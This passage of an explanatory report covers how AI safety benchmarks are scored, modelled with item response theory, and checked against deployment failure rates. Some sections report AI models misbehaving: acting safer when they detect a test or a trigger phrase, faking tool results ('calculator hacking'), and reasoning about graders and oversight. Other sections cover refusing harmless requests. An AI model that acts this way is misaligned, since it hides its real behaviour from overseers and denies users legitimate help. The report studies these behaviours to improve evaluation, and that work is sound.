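The HarmBench classifier made Llama 3 look more robust because it missed 16 of that model's failures, mostly fake news and fake reviews. OpenAI Moderation made Llama 3 look less robust because it flagged 34 safe responses. Nearly all of these were refusals, mostly of requests about bombs or other weapons, and Moderation received the responses without the requests. After correction for multiple comparisons, only Moderation's gap, which came mainly from false alarms, was statistically significant.

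Some of the disagreement came from different definitions of failure rather than mistakes. When asked for fake news, a model might write an absurd story that nobody would believe. A judge that looks for refusal phrases counts this as a failure, while one that checks whether the text could cause harm may not. The failure rate also depends on the cutoff. When one GPT-4o judge rated harm from 1 to 5, the rate was 4.6% if scores of 3 or more counted as failures, but 1.3% if only a 5 did.

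The large difference between the two attacks remained under all eight judges, with the second attack's success rate 58 to 91 percentage points higher than GCG's. The human labels came from one person and the models were small, so the exact error rates may not apply elsewhere. But changing the judge could easily create or remove a gap of two or three points between models, which is common in system cards.

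### What item response theory can absorb

An item includes its scoring rule, so the simplest approach is to treat the same prompt with a different judge or a different *K* as a different item. If every model in the calibration cohort was scored with the same judge and *K*, the estimated difficulties already include their effects.

The many-facet Rasch model goes further by giving the judge a parameter of its own. As *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) explains, it extends the Rasch model with other influences on the score, such as how severe a rater is. With a severity *s*ⱼ for judge *j*, and a term for attempts when failures are rare, the model becomes

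log-odds that model *m* passes item *i* = θₘ − *b*ᵢ − *s*ⱼ − ln *K*.

A model with θ = 1 that makes a single attempt at an item with *b* = 0 fails 27% of the time with a judge of severity 0 and 50% of the time with a judge of severity 1. If both judges score some of the same responses, the tester can estimate the difference in severity and adjust the failure rates for it.

The ln *K* term is valid only if extra attempts affect every model alike. They have no effect on a model that always gives the same response to the same prompt, but can greatly raise the failure rate of one whose responses vary. If the attacker learns from each refusal, the attempts aren't independent and the formula doesn't apply.

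A severity term also can't represent a judge that flags 2% of all safe responses. Under the equation above, a safe enough model's failure rate approaches zero, but with this judge it can't go below 2%. The analyst can add a floor to each item's curve, but estimating the floor requires more data.

The problem is harder when a judge errs more on some models than on others. Severity then depends on the model as well as the judge, and the equation contains θₘ − *s*ⱼₘ. With one judge, the data determine only this difference. A model judged one unit too harshly produces the same results as a model that is one unit less safe and judged fairly. More items won't help, because the same error affects all of them.

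If the judge's bias affects only some items, as with Moderation and refusals that mention weapons, it may show up as differential item functioning, meaning that Llama 3 would do worse on those items than its other results predict. Adding a second judge can show that the two judges treat a model differently, but not which one is wrong. To find that out, the tester needs trusted human labels for a sample of each model's responses.

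## What has item response theory found in safety benchmarks, and how far can the fits be trusted?

If several test suites measure the same ability, they should rank models in the same order, apart from noise. In August 2026, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues published the largest check so far of whether safety benchmarks do this. They tested 192 language models on eight benchmarks with 5,255 items. The models ranged from open models with a billion parameters to commercial GPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok models.

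Five of the benchmarks (AdvBench, HarmBench, SORRY-Bench, Do-Not-Answer and AHB) test whether a model refuses harmful requests. OR-Bench-Hard tests whether it answers harmless requests that sound harmful. TruthfulQA tests whether it repeats common falsehoods, and Health-ORSC covers health requests whose harm depends on context.

### At least two abilities

The researchers fitted the two-parameter model to each benchmark separately, so every model tested got eight θs. They then used factor analysis to look for a few hidden quantities that could account for the correlations between the eight θs. For the 134 models with a valid score on every item, one factor explained 47% of the variance in ability, two explained 69% and three explained 77%.

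Capability tests come much closer to having a single factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that one factor explained 75% of the variance across ten capability benchmarks and 156 models.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues named their three factors after the benchmarks that went together:

- Refusal strictness has HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and AHB at one end and OR-Bench-Hard at the other.
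- Truthfulness combines TruthfulQA and Do-Not-Answer, and is almost uncorrelated with refusal strictness.
- Contextual harm combines AdvBench and Health-ORSC, and has a correlation of 0.65 with refusal strictness.

Some of these groupings are odd. Do-Not-Answer consists of requests that a model should refuse, and AdvBench of blunt harmful requests with little context. But AdvBench and Health-ORSC are the only two benchmarks in the suite that judge responses with a program that matches phrases, so the third factor may partly reflect how responses were judged instead of how the models behaved.

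The statistical evidence for a third factor is also weaker. The researchers compared their results with random data in two ways; one supported three factors and the other supported two. When they fitted all the items at once, adding a second ability improved predictions for new models about twice as much as adding a third. They regard "at least two" factors as the firm result.

### How often two benchmarks disagree

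Models' abilities on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench correlated at 0.89, so the two benchmarks are largely redundant. Both correlated negatively with ability on OR-Bench-Hard, between −0.67 and −0.77, meaning that models that were better at refusing harmful requests tended to be worse at answering harmless ones.

If models' abilities on two benchmarks follow a joint normal distribution with correlation ρ, two models picked at random rank in opposite orders on the two benchmarks with probability arccos(ρ)/π.

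| Benchmarks | Correlation of abilities | Pairs of models in opposite orders |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench and SORRY-Bench | 0.89 | 15% |
| AdvBench and Health-ORSC | 0.58 | 30% |
| AHB and TruthfulQA | −0.56 | 69% |
| HarmBench or SORRY-Bench, and OR-Bench-Hard | −0.67 to −0.77 | 73% to 78% |

Noise in the estimated abilities causes some of the reversals in the first two rows, but it can't explain the rates in the last two, because independent noise pushes the reversal rate towards 50% and never past it. A difference in difficulty can't explain them either, because it doesn't change the order of models that differ in only one ability. Training a model to refuse more often could improve its results on HarmBench and worsen them on OR-Bench-Hard, so its developer could truthfully report progress while a rival reports, also truthfully, that the same model got worse.

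An average of such benchmarks is hard to interpret because the abilities they measure are only weakly related. Across all eight, the average correlation between the abilities measured by two benchmarks was only 0.10. When Fonseca Rivera and colleagues reversed the sign of OR-Bench-Hard before averaging, 25 randomly chosen items reproduced the combined ranking much better, and their rank correlation with the full score rose from 0.65 to 0.82.

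But the reversed score rewards a model for refusing harmless requests, so it measures strictness better and safety worse. A combined score can still be useful to someone who agrees with its weights. The researchers recommend that evaluators justify those weights and report distinct abilities separately. Otherwise, an index with three refusal benchmarks counts refusal three times, probably unintentionally.

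### Mixtures inside one benchmark

A single benchmark can also measure several abilities. *BenchMIRT* (2026), a tool from the AI research institute Ai2, fits several abilities at once to results on individual items. Ai2 applied it to the results of 100 open models on more than 34,000 questions from 16 benchmarks, without labels for what each benchmark was meant to measure. The fit produced two main abilities, which Ai2 identified as safety and general reasoning.

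One of the benchmarks, WildJailbreak, contains 2,000 harmful prompts and 250 harmless ones that test for excessive refusal. Results on the harmful prompts mostly reflected the safety dimension, and results on the harmless ones mostly reflected reasoning. The overall failure rate combines both kinds of failure. A model that refuses every prompt fails the 250 harmless ones, which gives it a failure rate of 11.1%. A model that answers every harmless prompt and complies with 12.5% of the harmful ones has the same failure rate.

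Scores on two other benchmarks that people usually classify as safety tests tracked reasoning. Scores on BBQ, which tests for social stereotypes, correlated at 0.85 with general reasoning and almost not at all with safety. WMDP tests for dangerous knowledge of subjects such as biology, and a model passes by not knowing the answers. Its scores correlated at −0.89 with reasoning, so models that reason better generally fail more of it.

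Ai2 warns that a different set of benchmarks could produce different dimensions, so its safety dimension is not the same quantity as refusal strictness in the eight-benchmark study. In both analyses, though, harmful and harmless prompts needed separate scores. The models in Ai2's analysis all date from March 2025 or earlier.

HarmBench also mixes different kinds of request. Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026), in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, examined its results for 81 models in HELM Safety, a public collection of safety results. About half of the 398 items were direct harmful requests, a quarter placed a harmful request in a longer context, and a quarter asked for copyrighted text such as song lyrics. Whether a model reproduces lyrics depends heavily on what it memorised, as well as on its tendency to refuse.

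The researchers hid a fifth of the responses and tested how well each fit predicted them. The best fit with one ability gave the actual responses an average probability of about 72% (a geometric average, converted from the paper's log-loss). With a separate ability for each of the three kinds of item, this rose to 77%. Without the copyright items, moving from one ability to two raised it only from 74.6% to 75.7%, so a single ability describes the rest of HarmBench fairly well.

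Treating several abilities as one can also make items look biased. When Stewart and colleagues matched OpenAI and Anthropic models on one overall ability, the two groups still differed significantly on 13 items. When they matched on the ability for each kind of item, only one such item remained. The items may have looked unusually hard for one developer's models because overall ability was a poor basis for matching. But the comparison included only 21 OpenAI and 11 Anthropic models, and matching on the narrower abilities could have hidden real differences between the developers.

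### Is refusal a single ability?

Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* that safety is mainly one-dimensional. When they tested models on MultiJail, a set of harmful prompts in ten languages and 18 categories of harm, the main dimension in the results was 7.37 times as strong as the second, above the required ratio of 3. On another set, XSafety, the ratio was 3.31, which they called borderline.

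The studies are compatible if refusing harmful requests is roughly one ability and safety as a whole involves several. MultiJail tests only whether models refuse harmful requests, so it can't reveal a trade-off with answering harmless ones or a separate ability for truthfulness. Its 61 test-takers were only 16 models, many of them tested at several randomness settings, so it provides weaker evidence than 61 separate models would.

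Zhang and colleagues also showed that noise can make one ability look like many. They simulated responses that depended on a single ability. With one response per item, the main dimension explained 24% of the variance, compared with 73% when they averaged ten responses per item. The eight-benchmark study collected only one response per item, but it combined hundreds of items into each θ before looking for factors, which should have removed much of this noise.

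There isn't yet enough data to tell whether safety benchmarks for AI agents share a common factor. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) compared 18 models on several of these benchmarks. A test against random data supported no common factor, and the researchers declined to infer one. An apparent trade-off between two of the benchmarks in a smaller group of models disappeared in the full group.

### From 95.7% to 99.9%

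Even with one ability, the size of a gap in θ is hard to interpret. In *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026) fitted the two-parameter model to six safety benchmarks. On one of them, Anthropic Red Team, 67 of the 77 models responded safely to more than 95% of the 1,000 items, but their θs still ranged from 1.19 to 6.06. The researchers note that two models scoring 95.7% and 99.9% can differ by nearly five units of ability.

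The raw scores already separate those two models, because one failed 43 items and the other failed one. The gap between them is 3.8 in log-odds, so most of the five units comes from switching to a scale that stretches differences near 100%. The fit added little about which models were safer, since the ranking by θ correlated at 0.97 or higher with the ranking by raw score on every benchmark.

At the top of the scale, a few items have a large effect. Spagliardi and colleagues estimated each model's ability by finding the θ that satisfies

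θ = Σ *a*ⱼ(*y*ⱼ − *P*ⱼ(θ)),

where *y*ⱼ is 1 if the response to item *j* was safe and 0 if it wasn't, and *P*ⱼ(θ) is the predicted probability of a safe response. The θ on the left comes from assuming that abilities follow a bell curve around 0, which pulls extreme estimates inwards.

To see how this works, suppose all 1,000 items have *a* = 1 and are equally difficult, with the difficulty set so that 43 failures give θ = 1.19. The formula then gives:

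| Failures out of 1,000 | Estimated θ |
|---|---|
| 43 | 1.19 |
| 22 | 1.83 |
| 10 | 2.49 |
| 5 | 2.94 |
| 1 | 3.51 |

Going from ten failures to one involves less than 1% of the items but accounts for 44% of the range between the first and last rows. If the judge wrongly flagged one more response, θ would fall by 0.17 for the best model but by only 0.02 for the model with 43 failures. The real spread was wider than in this example because real items differ in difficulty and discrimination. Models at the two ends clearly differ in safety, but the order among those with only a few failures could easily change.

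The units are also misleading, because a gap of five units is not five standard deviations of this cohort. The fit assumed that abilities have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, which would put about 12% of models above 1.19, but at least 87% were above it. A likely reason is that the fit also assumed difficulties close to 0, so only high abilities for most models could account for the high pass rates.

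### Shorter tests

Item response theory can let testers use far fewer items, because many items barely help distinguish safer models from less safe ones. Testers can pick a fixed set of informative items or use an adaptive test, which chooses each new item to suit the current estimate of the model's ability.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that about ten adaptively chosen items were enough to rank models on HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard in nearly the same order as the full benchmarks, with rank correlations of 0.92 to 0.94. On AIR-Bench 2024, which has 5,694 items, Spagliardi and colleagues reached 0.91 with six adaptively chosen items, compared with 0.73 for six random ones.

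The advantage of adaptive selection often disappears in longer tests. With 50 items, random selection predicted the full score at least as well as adaptive selection on five of the eight benchmarks. On SafetyBench, a large multiple-choice test, methods based on item response theory had a rank correlation of about 0.71 with 19 items, against 0.46 for random selection. But random selection reached 0.90 first, with about 556 items, while the adaptive method was still at 0.82 with 3,000. SafetyBench had 11,435 items but results from only 29 models, so poor estimates of the item parameters may have made the adaptive method select the wrong items.

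These studies all measure success by how well a short version reproduces the full benchmark's scores. If the benchmark rewards excessive refusal or its judge flags harmless text, a short version that reproduces the scores perfectly will have the same faults. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues say that a shorter test doesn't show that the benchmark predicts safety in deployment, or that its items will remain informative for future models. The held-out models also came from the same cohorts as the calibration models, and often from the same families, which makes them easier to predict than a new kind of model would be.

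Ai2 warns that someone who knows which safety questions are most informative could remove them and leave an evaluation that an unsafe model would pass.

### Catching a model on its best behaviour

A fitted item response model also shows which response patterns are unlikely. A language model that fails easy items and passes hard ones may still have a normal-looking failure rate. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used unlikely patterns to look for models that behave more safely during tests than they normally do. They created examples of this behaviour by telling models that they were being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible.

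At a threshold that wrongly flagged 10% of ordinary models, the pattern of responses revealed a model that became cautious only on its weakest category of harm in 90% of runs, and one that became cautious only after a trigger phrase in 97%. When the model became cautious on everything, the method detected it in only 35% of runs, because its responses looked like those of a safer model. Its θ rose by a median of 1.69. Comparing the new θ with an earlier one detected 84% of these cases, but this requires a trustworthy earlier result. A model trained to evade detection would probably be harder to detect than one following a prompt.

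### Many items, few test-takers

Safety benchmarks, unlike school exams, usually have far more items than test-takers, which makes the item parameters hard to estimate.

Even a tester who already knew every model's ability and an item's discrimination would be quite uncertain about the item's difficulty. Suppose abilities follow a standard normal distribution and the item's discrimination is *a* = 1. With 30 models, the standard error of the difficulty is 0.40 for an item at *b* = 0 and 0.75 for an easy item at *b* = −3. With 170 models, the standard errors are 0.17 and 0.31. Real fits are less precise because they have to estimate abilities, discriminations and difficulties together.

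Discrimination estimates cause more trouble, especially when the tester uses them to pick the best items. Some items seem to separate models sharply only because the cohort happened to split neatly on them. Among hundreds of items, those with the highest estimates will include many of these.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues measured the problem by splitting their cohort into two random halves. They picked the 25 items with the highest estimated discrimination in one half, then re-estimated the discrimination of those items in the other. Averaged over ten splits, the second estimate was only 28% of the first on AdvBench and 38% on HarmBench. When they regularised the fit by penalising extreme parameter values, these figures rose to 68% and 76%.

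Information grows with the square of discrimination. For models near the items' difficulty, the AdvBench items chosen without regularisation would therefore provide only about 8% of the information predicted from the first fit. With regularisation, they would provide about 46%, so the standard error of θ would still be about 1.5 times as large as expected. The full cohort has twice as many models as each half, so its estimates should be more reliable than those from either half.

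In *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) tested four common estimation tools under 18,000 sets of conditions. They used simulated responses based on six widely used language-model benchmarks, so they knew the true values the tools should recover. The classical methods could become impractical on large benchmarks. The faster methods could give unreliable item parameters and rankings when there were few models or when abilities didn't follow a bell curve. Anthropic Red Team has both problems, with 77 models bunched near the top.

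The HarmBench audit contains a warning sign of this kind. Stewart and colleagues found that, with one ability, the Rasch model predicted hidden responses much better than the two-parameter model, with losses of 0.330 and 0.470 (lower is better). The software had probably failed to find the best parameters for the two-parameter model, which can copy any Rasch fit by making all discriminations equal. Fitting noise would not explain the result, because it would have produced a low loss on the data used for fitting, and the paper's other figures imply that this loss was also about 0.47. The comparison above therefore used the researchers' best fit with one ability, which had a loss of 0.322.

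According to *Model or Scaffold?* (2026), a study of coding agents, Jiang and colleagues found that 30 test-takers were too few to recover item parameters well. They recommend a check that any tester can run:

1. Fit the model to the real responses.
2. Use the fitted parameters to simulate new tables with the same number of models and items.
3. Fit each simulated table in the same way.
4. Compare the new estimates with the parameters that produced the data.

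If the estimates are far off even on simulated data, the tester shouldn't rely on the original ones. But passing this check doesn't show that the original estimates are reliable, because the simulated data satisfy all the model's assumptions and real responses may not.

### Related models and missing items

One of those assumptions is that the test-takers are independent. The 192 models came from 36 developers, with 36 models from Alibaba alone, and several others are retrained versions of Meta's Llama models. Related models tend to fail the same items, so these 192 models provide less information than 192 unrelated models would, just as 50 variants of one prompt provide less information than 50 separate prompts. Large families also have more influence on the item parameters. If one large family fails a prompt unusually often, the prompt's estimated difficulty rises for all the models.

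Repeating the test can also change the results. When Fonseca Rivera and colleagues collected responses again from the same services, the median service got a different result on 2.8% of Do-Not-Answer items, but on 25% of TruthfulQA items. They attribute the higher figure partly to TruthfulQA's judge, which applies a cutoff to the response's similarity to reference answers. When a quarter of the results change between runs, the estimate for any one item contains a lot of noise.

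The researchers also dropped 188 items, either because they had no valid responses or because every model got the same result. If a new model fails an item that all the others passed, its θ won't reflect the failure because the item is no longer in the test. Safety testers should keep such items and report the results separately.

These problems affect some findings more than others. In the eight-benchmark study, each θ is estimated from at least 200 items, while each item's parameters are estimated from fewer than 200 models. The negative correlation between HarmBench and OR-Bench-Hard is therefore much better established than the discrimination of any single prompt. Spagliardi and colleagues add that item parameters describe how an item behaves for a particular group of models and aren't fixed properties of the item. A tester has to check them again before using them for new models.

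### When refusing more is worse

The two-parameter model assumes that more ability always raises the chance of success. This makes sense for arithmetic, but refusal is a tendency, and a model can have too much of it. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) calls such tendencies propensities and argues that many tasks have an ideal band, with failures when a model has too little or too much of the propensity.

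Their model gives each item a lower limit *b*ₗ and an upper limit *b*ᵤ:

P(success) = *A* σ(*a*(θ − *b*ₗ)) σ(*a*(*b*ᵤ − θ)).

The first σ falls when the propensity is too weak, and the second falls when the propensity is too strong. The constant *A* makes the probability 100% in the middle of the band. The researchers increase *a* for narrow bands, which keeps the probability near 50% at the limits. If there is no upper limit, the second σ equals 1 and the formula becomes the ordinary two-parameter model.

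Here θ is a model's strictness, so a higher value means more refusals and isn't necessarily safer. Take a moderate model at θ = 1 and a very strict one at θ = 4, and set *a* = 1 before the adjustment for narrow bands:

| Item | Strictness needed | Moderate model fails | Strict model fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful request | Above 0 | 26.9% | 1.8% |
| Harmless request that sounds harmful | Below 2 | 26.9% | 88.1% |
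| Ambiguous request that needs a careful answer | −1 to 3 | 0% | 82.7% |

The strict model does much better on harmful requests and much worse on the other two kinds. No single ranking of the models holds for all three kinds, so the proof that a safer model has a lower expected failure rate on every suite doesn't apply. This pattern matches the negative correlations between HarmBench and OR-Bench-Hard.

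Romero-Alvarado and colleagues studied a preference for red or blue, risk aversion, introversion, and a habit of answering questions beyond one's knowledge, but not refusal itself. GPT-4.1 used a scoring guide to set the limits for each item, and the researchers used prompts to push twelve models towards either extreme. In most cases, the estimated propensity had a correlation of at least 0.9 with the prompted one.

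Predictions of which items a model would pass improved slightly when the predictor used propensities as well as the capabilities each item requires. The area under the ROC curve, a measure of predictive accuracy where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, rose by 0.019 on benchmarks the predictor hadn't seen. On new items from benchmarks it had seen, the gain was 0.0015, which is indistinguishable from zero.

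A big advantage of setting the limits with a language model is that the tester doesn't need a large cohort to calibrate the items. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) builds on this approach with scoring guides and generated items for a general set of propensities. But the results depend on how good the language model's judgement is, and language models have been poor at estimating how hard exam questions are.

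For refusal, a simpler fix is to keep the ordinary model but calibrate clearly harmful requests and harmless requests as separate suites, then report both abilities. The assumption that more refusal is safer is fair for clearly harmful requests, such as a request for help building a bomb, because no amount of refusing is too much. The two-sided model would help most with ambiguous requests, where both a flat refusal and full compliance can be failures.

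## Do failure rates on test suites predict behaviour in deployment?

A model's benchmark scores can stay the same while its behaviour gets worse. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a study in which models trained to sound warm and empathetic became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as promoting conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice. Their benchmark scores were still similar to those of more reliable models.

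The direct way to check a failure rate against deployment is to make a forecast before release and count the failures afterwards. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) did this with OpenAI's models in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, comparing an ordinary suite of hard prompts with their own method, deployment simulation.

### Replaying old conversations

Deployment simulation has four steps:

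1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model, and cut each one off after a message from the user.
2. Have the new model write the next response.
3. Have a judge, here GPT-5 Thinking, mark the failures in each category. The failure rate is the forecast.
4. After release, run the same judge on the new model's real conversations and compare.

Each test item is the opening of a conversation from deployment traffic. Nobody picks these openings for their difficulty, so the failure rate on them applies to deployment without conversion.

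The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four deployments (GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4) between August 2025 and March 2026. It left out business accounts, coding agents, conversations with attached files and users who don't share their data. For GPT-5.4, the researchers forecast 20 categories of behaviour. Eleven were kinds of disallowed content, and most of the others were forms of deception, such as making up a tool's results.

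The researchers registered forecasts on 6 March, before GPT-5.4's release. On 20 April, after the release, they replaced them with forecasts from a more realistic simulation. Nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until 21 April. Their forecasts for the earlier models were retrospective.

The same judge scores the forecast and the outcome, so a close match shows only that the judge flags about as many responses as expected. The flags could still be wrong. A judge that wrongly flagged 0.02% of safe responses would add 20 per 100,000 to both rates, which is more than the measured rate for most categories of disallowed content.

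### Predicting the direction of change

The rival forecast came from Challenging Prompts, another name for OpenAI's Production Benchmarks, the suite built from real conversations that had caused failures.

The two methods share nine categories, and the four deployments give three changes of model, so there are 27 cases in which a behaviour could become more or less common. In 13 of them, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction of the change correctly in 12 of these 13 cases, and the test suite in 7.

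That gap depends heavily on extremism, which accounts for three of the suite's six misses. Every model had a failure rate of 0% in that category, so the suite predicted no change, which Williams and colleagues counted as wrong. Without extremism, the suite scores 7 out of 10 against 9 out of 10, and the remaining difference comes from two cases about violent wrongdoing. In the 14 cases with smaller changes, the suite did slightly better, with 9 correct against 8, though many of those changes may be noise.

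The extremism cases are still fair evidence against the suite. The real rate rose from 0.8 to 4.6 per 100,000 responses between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, and a suite that every model passes can't detect such a rise.

The suite's failure rates also tended to rise or fall together across categories. Between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, they rose in all eight of the other categories, while the rates in deployment rose in four and fell in four. With GPT-5.2, the suite's rates fell in all eight, while the rates in deployment fell in five. The hard prompts may mostly measure a general tendency to comply with doubtful requests, which would make them a poor guide to changes in a single category.

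### Converting suite scores into traffic rates

Because failure rates are so much higher on the suite than in traffic, the researchers converted one into the other with a formula fitted separately to each category:

log *q* = α log *x* + β,

where *x* is a model's failure rate on the suite and *q* is its failure rate in traffic. They estimated α and β from GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, then put in GPT-5.4's suite score.

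The formula assumes that the relation between the failure rates on the suite and in traffic has this shape and will be the same for the next model. Estimating two unknowns from only three models also makes the estimates sensitive to noise. α would be 1 if a single ability determined both rates, all items had the same discrimination, and failures were rare. Halving the suite's rate would then halve the rate in traffic.

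For sexual content, the published figures give an α of about −0.96. It is negative because the earlier models that failed more often on the suite failed less often in traffic. GPT-5.4 failed more often on the suite than GPT-5.2 (6.7% compared with 3.9%), so the formula predicted that the failure rate in traffic would fall from 88.7 to 53.9 per 100,000. It rose to 110.2, so simply expecting the traffic rate to rise with the suite rate would have given the right direction.

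For nonviolent wrongdoing, GPT-5.4 had no failures on the suite. Because zero has no logarithm, the researchers used a standard adjustment that adds half a failure. The resulting forecast, which depended on that added half, was 0.7 per 100,000, but the real rate was 11.4.

The test may also have changed. The study gives GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 failure rates of 16.3% and 7.7% on nonviolent wrongdoing, while OpenAI's April card gives 1.0% and 0.7%. A difference that large suggests the items, the judge or the models changed between the two sets of results, and the formula cannot account for this.

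These are the GPT-5.4 results for the nine shared categories, per 100,000 responses. The last column assumes GPT-5.4 would fail at the same rate as GPT-5.2.

| Category | Real rate | Simulation | Converted suite score | No change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 110.2 | 92.1 | 53.9 | 88.7 |
| Harassment | 63.4 | 36.5 | 47.6 | 56.0 |
| Hate | 39.0 | 25.1 | 18.6 | 17.9 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 15.9 | 15.9 | 23.7 | 25.0 |
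| Graphic violence | 13.7 | 11.5 | 12.1 | 11.4 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 12.3 | 7.9 | 6.6 | 7.2 |
| Nonviolent wrongdoing | 11.4 | 12.0 | 0.7 | 13.3 |
| Extremism | 4.6 | 1.3 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Self-harm | 3.7 | 5.5 | 4.5 | 5.1 |

The simulation was off by a factor of 1.5 on a geometric average, the no-change forecast by 1.6 and the converted suite score by about 2.9. Most of the suite's disadvantage comes from nonviolent wrongdoing and extremism, where GPT-5.4 had no failures on the suite. Without those two categories, the averages are 1.4, 1.5 and 1.6. So the suite's forecasts were reasonable when it recorded failures, but still no better than assuming no change.

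The registered statistical test favoured the simulation over the suite, with a *p*-value of 0.047. The value had been 0.006 before the researchers corrected an error that made the suite's forecasts look worse than they were. Because they made the correction after seeing the outcomes, they say the result shouldn't count as confirmation.

### The forecast of no change

The simulation scored better than the no-change forecast in 11 of the 20 categories but slightly worse on average (*p* = 0.66). The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail*, a news report on the study, gives the success rates of 92% and 54% for predicting direction but omits this result.

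Williams and colleagues point out that the simulation was closer than a forecast of no change in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in only 3 of the other 9. Large changes matter most to a developer, but nobody knows before release which rates will change, and a forecast of no change is bound to do badly on those that do.

The study also reports a correlation of 0.91 between forecast and real rates, on a logarithmic scale, across three deployments. A high correlation is easy to get here because some behaviours are more than a hundred times as common as others. Even a forecast based only on which behaviours are usually common would have a high correlation.

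The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, but the real rate was 35.2. GPT-5.2's rate had been 11.0, so the simulation predicted a decrease when the rate actually increased.

### Wrong prompts or wrong surroundings

A forecast can fail because users of the new model write different prompts, or because the simulation doesn't reproduce the conditions in which the model really works. To separate these, the researchers also ran GPT-5.4 on openings from its own deployment. The total error is then a product:

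forecast / real rate = (forecast / rerun) × (rerun / real rate).

The forecast and the rerun use the same model and software but different prompts, so the ratio between them measures the effect of the prompts. The rerun and the real rate share a source of prompts, so their ratio measures the effect of the simulated environment. The two ratios can cancel partly, or fully if one is 2 and the other is 0.5.

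Most of the largest errors came from the test environment. If it had matched deployment perfectly, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The researchers suspect the main cause was software that sampled responses differently from the live product, and they have since fixed it. Tools are harder to simulate, because the result of a web search or a command depends on the state of the outside world at that moment.

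So conversations with one GPT-5 model were fairly good substitutes for conversations with the next. That may not hold when a new model has abilities or tools that change what people ask for.

The real rate also changes during a deployment, so a forecast can be right for one week and wrong for another. In the median category, the rate varied more from week to week within one deployment than from one model to the next, though updates to the models' instructions may explain some of this.

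By July, when OpenAI used the method for GPT-5.6 Sol, the median error from the environment had fallen to a factor of 1.2. OpenAI now compares a simulation of the new model with a simulation of the old one, so that errors common to both cancel. The forecast rise in Sol's sexual-content failures came from such a comparison. OpenAI used a 10% significance threshold without correcting for multiple comparisons, so chance could easily explain one of the two changes it called significant. OpenAI also said it could not fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5, because the simulation had since changed too much.

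### Public conversations from 2023

Outside testers don't have OpenAI's logs. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tried the same method with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. The users got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in return for sharing their chats.

They had five OpenAI models write new final responses to about 100,000 of these conversations, then compared the failure rates with those in real traffic. For GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, the forecasts were off by a factor of roughly 3 on average, even though the conversations were two to three years old. Individual forecasts could be much further off, but across all five models, 95% were within a factor of 11 of the real rate.

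In the larger study, predictions from recent private conversations were off by an average factor of 1.75, compared with 2.44 for predictions from WildChat. WildChat correctly predicted which of two models would do better in a category 64% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. An outside tester could use it to tell common failures from rare ones, but not to decide which of two closely matched models does better.

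For six behaviours related to agentic work, such as lying about tools or claiming to have finished a task, Sheahan and Carroll report forecast errors about 37 times as large as in the other categories. That figure is hard to reconcile with their average error of 3.6 for all eight misalignment categories, which include these six, unless they averaged the errors differently. But it makes sense that the forecasts were worse for these behaviours, because about two-thirds of the sampled conversations had no more than two user messages, and the old chats contain little of the long, tool-based work that models do now.

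Some of these categories are easier to judge from the model's private reasoning, which outsiders usually can't see. When the reasoning was hidden from the judge, the average error of misalignment forecasts rose only from 3.6 to 4.0, but forecasts of concealed uncertainty became about three times worse.

### Agreement with Petri

Sheahan and Carroll also compared 15 models from four companies on 10,000 WildChat prompts. They used GPT-5.4 Thinking to judge whether each response contained any misaligned behaviour, without giving it a list of categories. They compared the resulting ranking of models with published results from Petri, an Anthropic tool that generates long artificial conversations to draw out serious misbehaviour such as deception or resistance to oversight.

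Eleven models appeared in both sets of results. The rank correlation was 0.973, and the two methods gave the same order for 53 of the 55 pairs. The order transferred between two very different item populations, ordinary chats from 2023 and artificial conversations about high-stakes misconduct.

Sheahan and Carroll give two possible explanations for the agreement between WildChat results and Petri's overall score. Ordinary failures may reflect a broad safety tendency that also affects behaviour when the stakes are high. Or Petri's overall score may depend largely on ordinary failures, such as complying too readily or making things up, in which case the agreement is weak evidence about the rarer misconduct that Petri was built to find. They don't know which is correct. Comparing WildChat results with Petri's scores for each kind of misconduct would help to distinguish the two. If newer models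 tend to be better at everything, release dates alone could also produce some of the agreement.

An OpenAI model judging OpenAI's models might favour them, as Sheahan and Carroll acknowledge. Replacing the judge with o3 reversed only 5 of 105 pairs, but o3 is also an OpenAI model and could have the same bias. The close match with a competitor's tool is better evidence that the bias was small. Neither ranking can be checked against deployment for the other companies' models, because their real failure rates are private.

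### When an item looks like a test

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would with a real user. The item is then easier than the same situation would be in deployment, and the failure rate is too low. Williams and colleagues measured how often GPT-5.2's conversations gave the test away:

| | Real traffic | Simulation | Scheming tests | Reward hacking tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
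| A separate copy of the model calls it a test when asked | 5.4% | 5.1% | 99.99% | 100% |
| The model's reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 26.8% | 1.2% |
| The model's reasoning considers graders or oversight | 0.12% | 0.076% | 61.9% | 76.0% |

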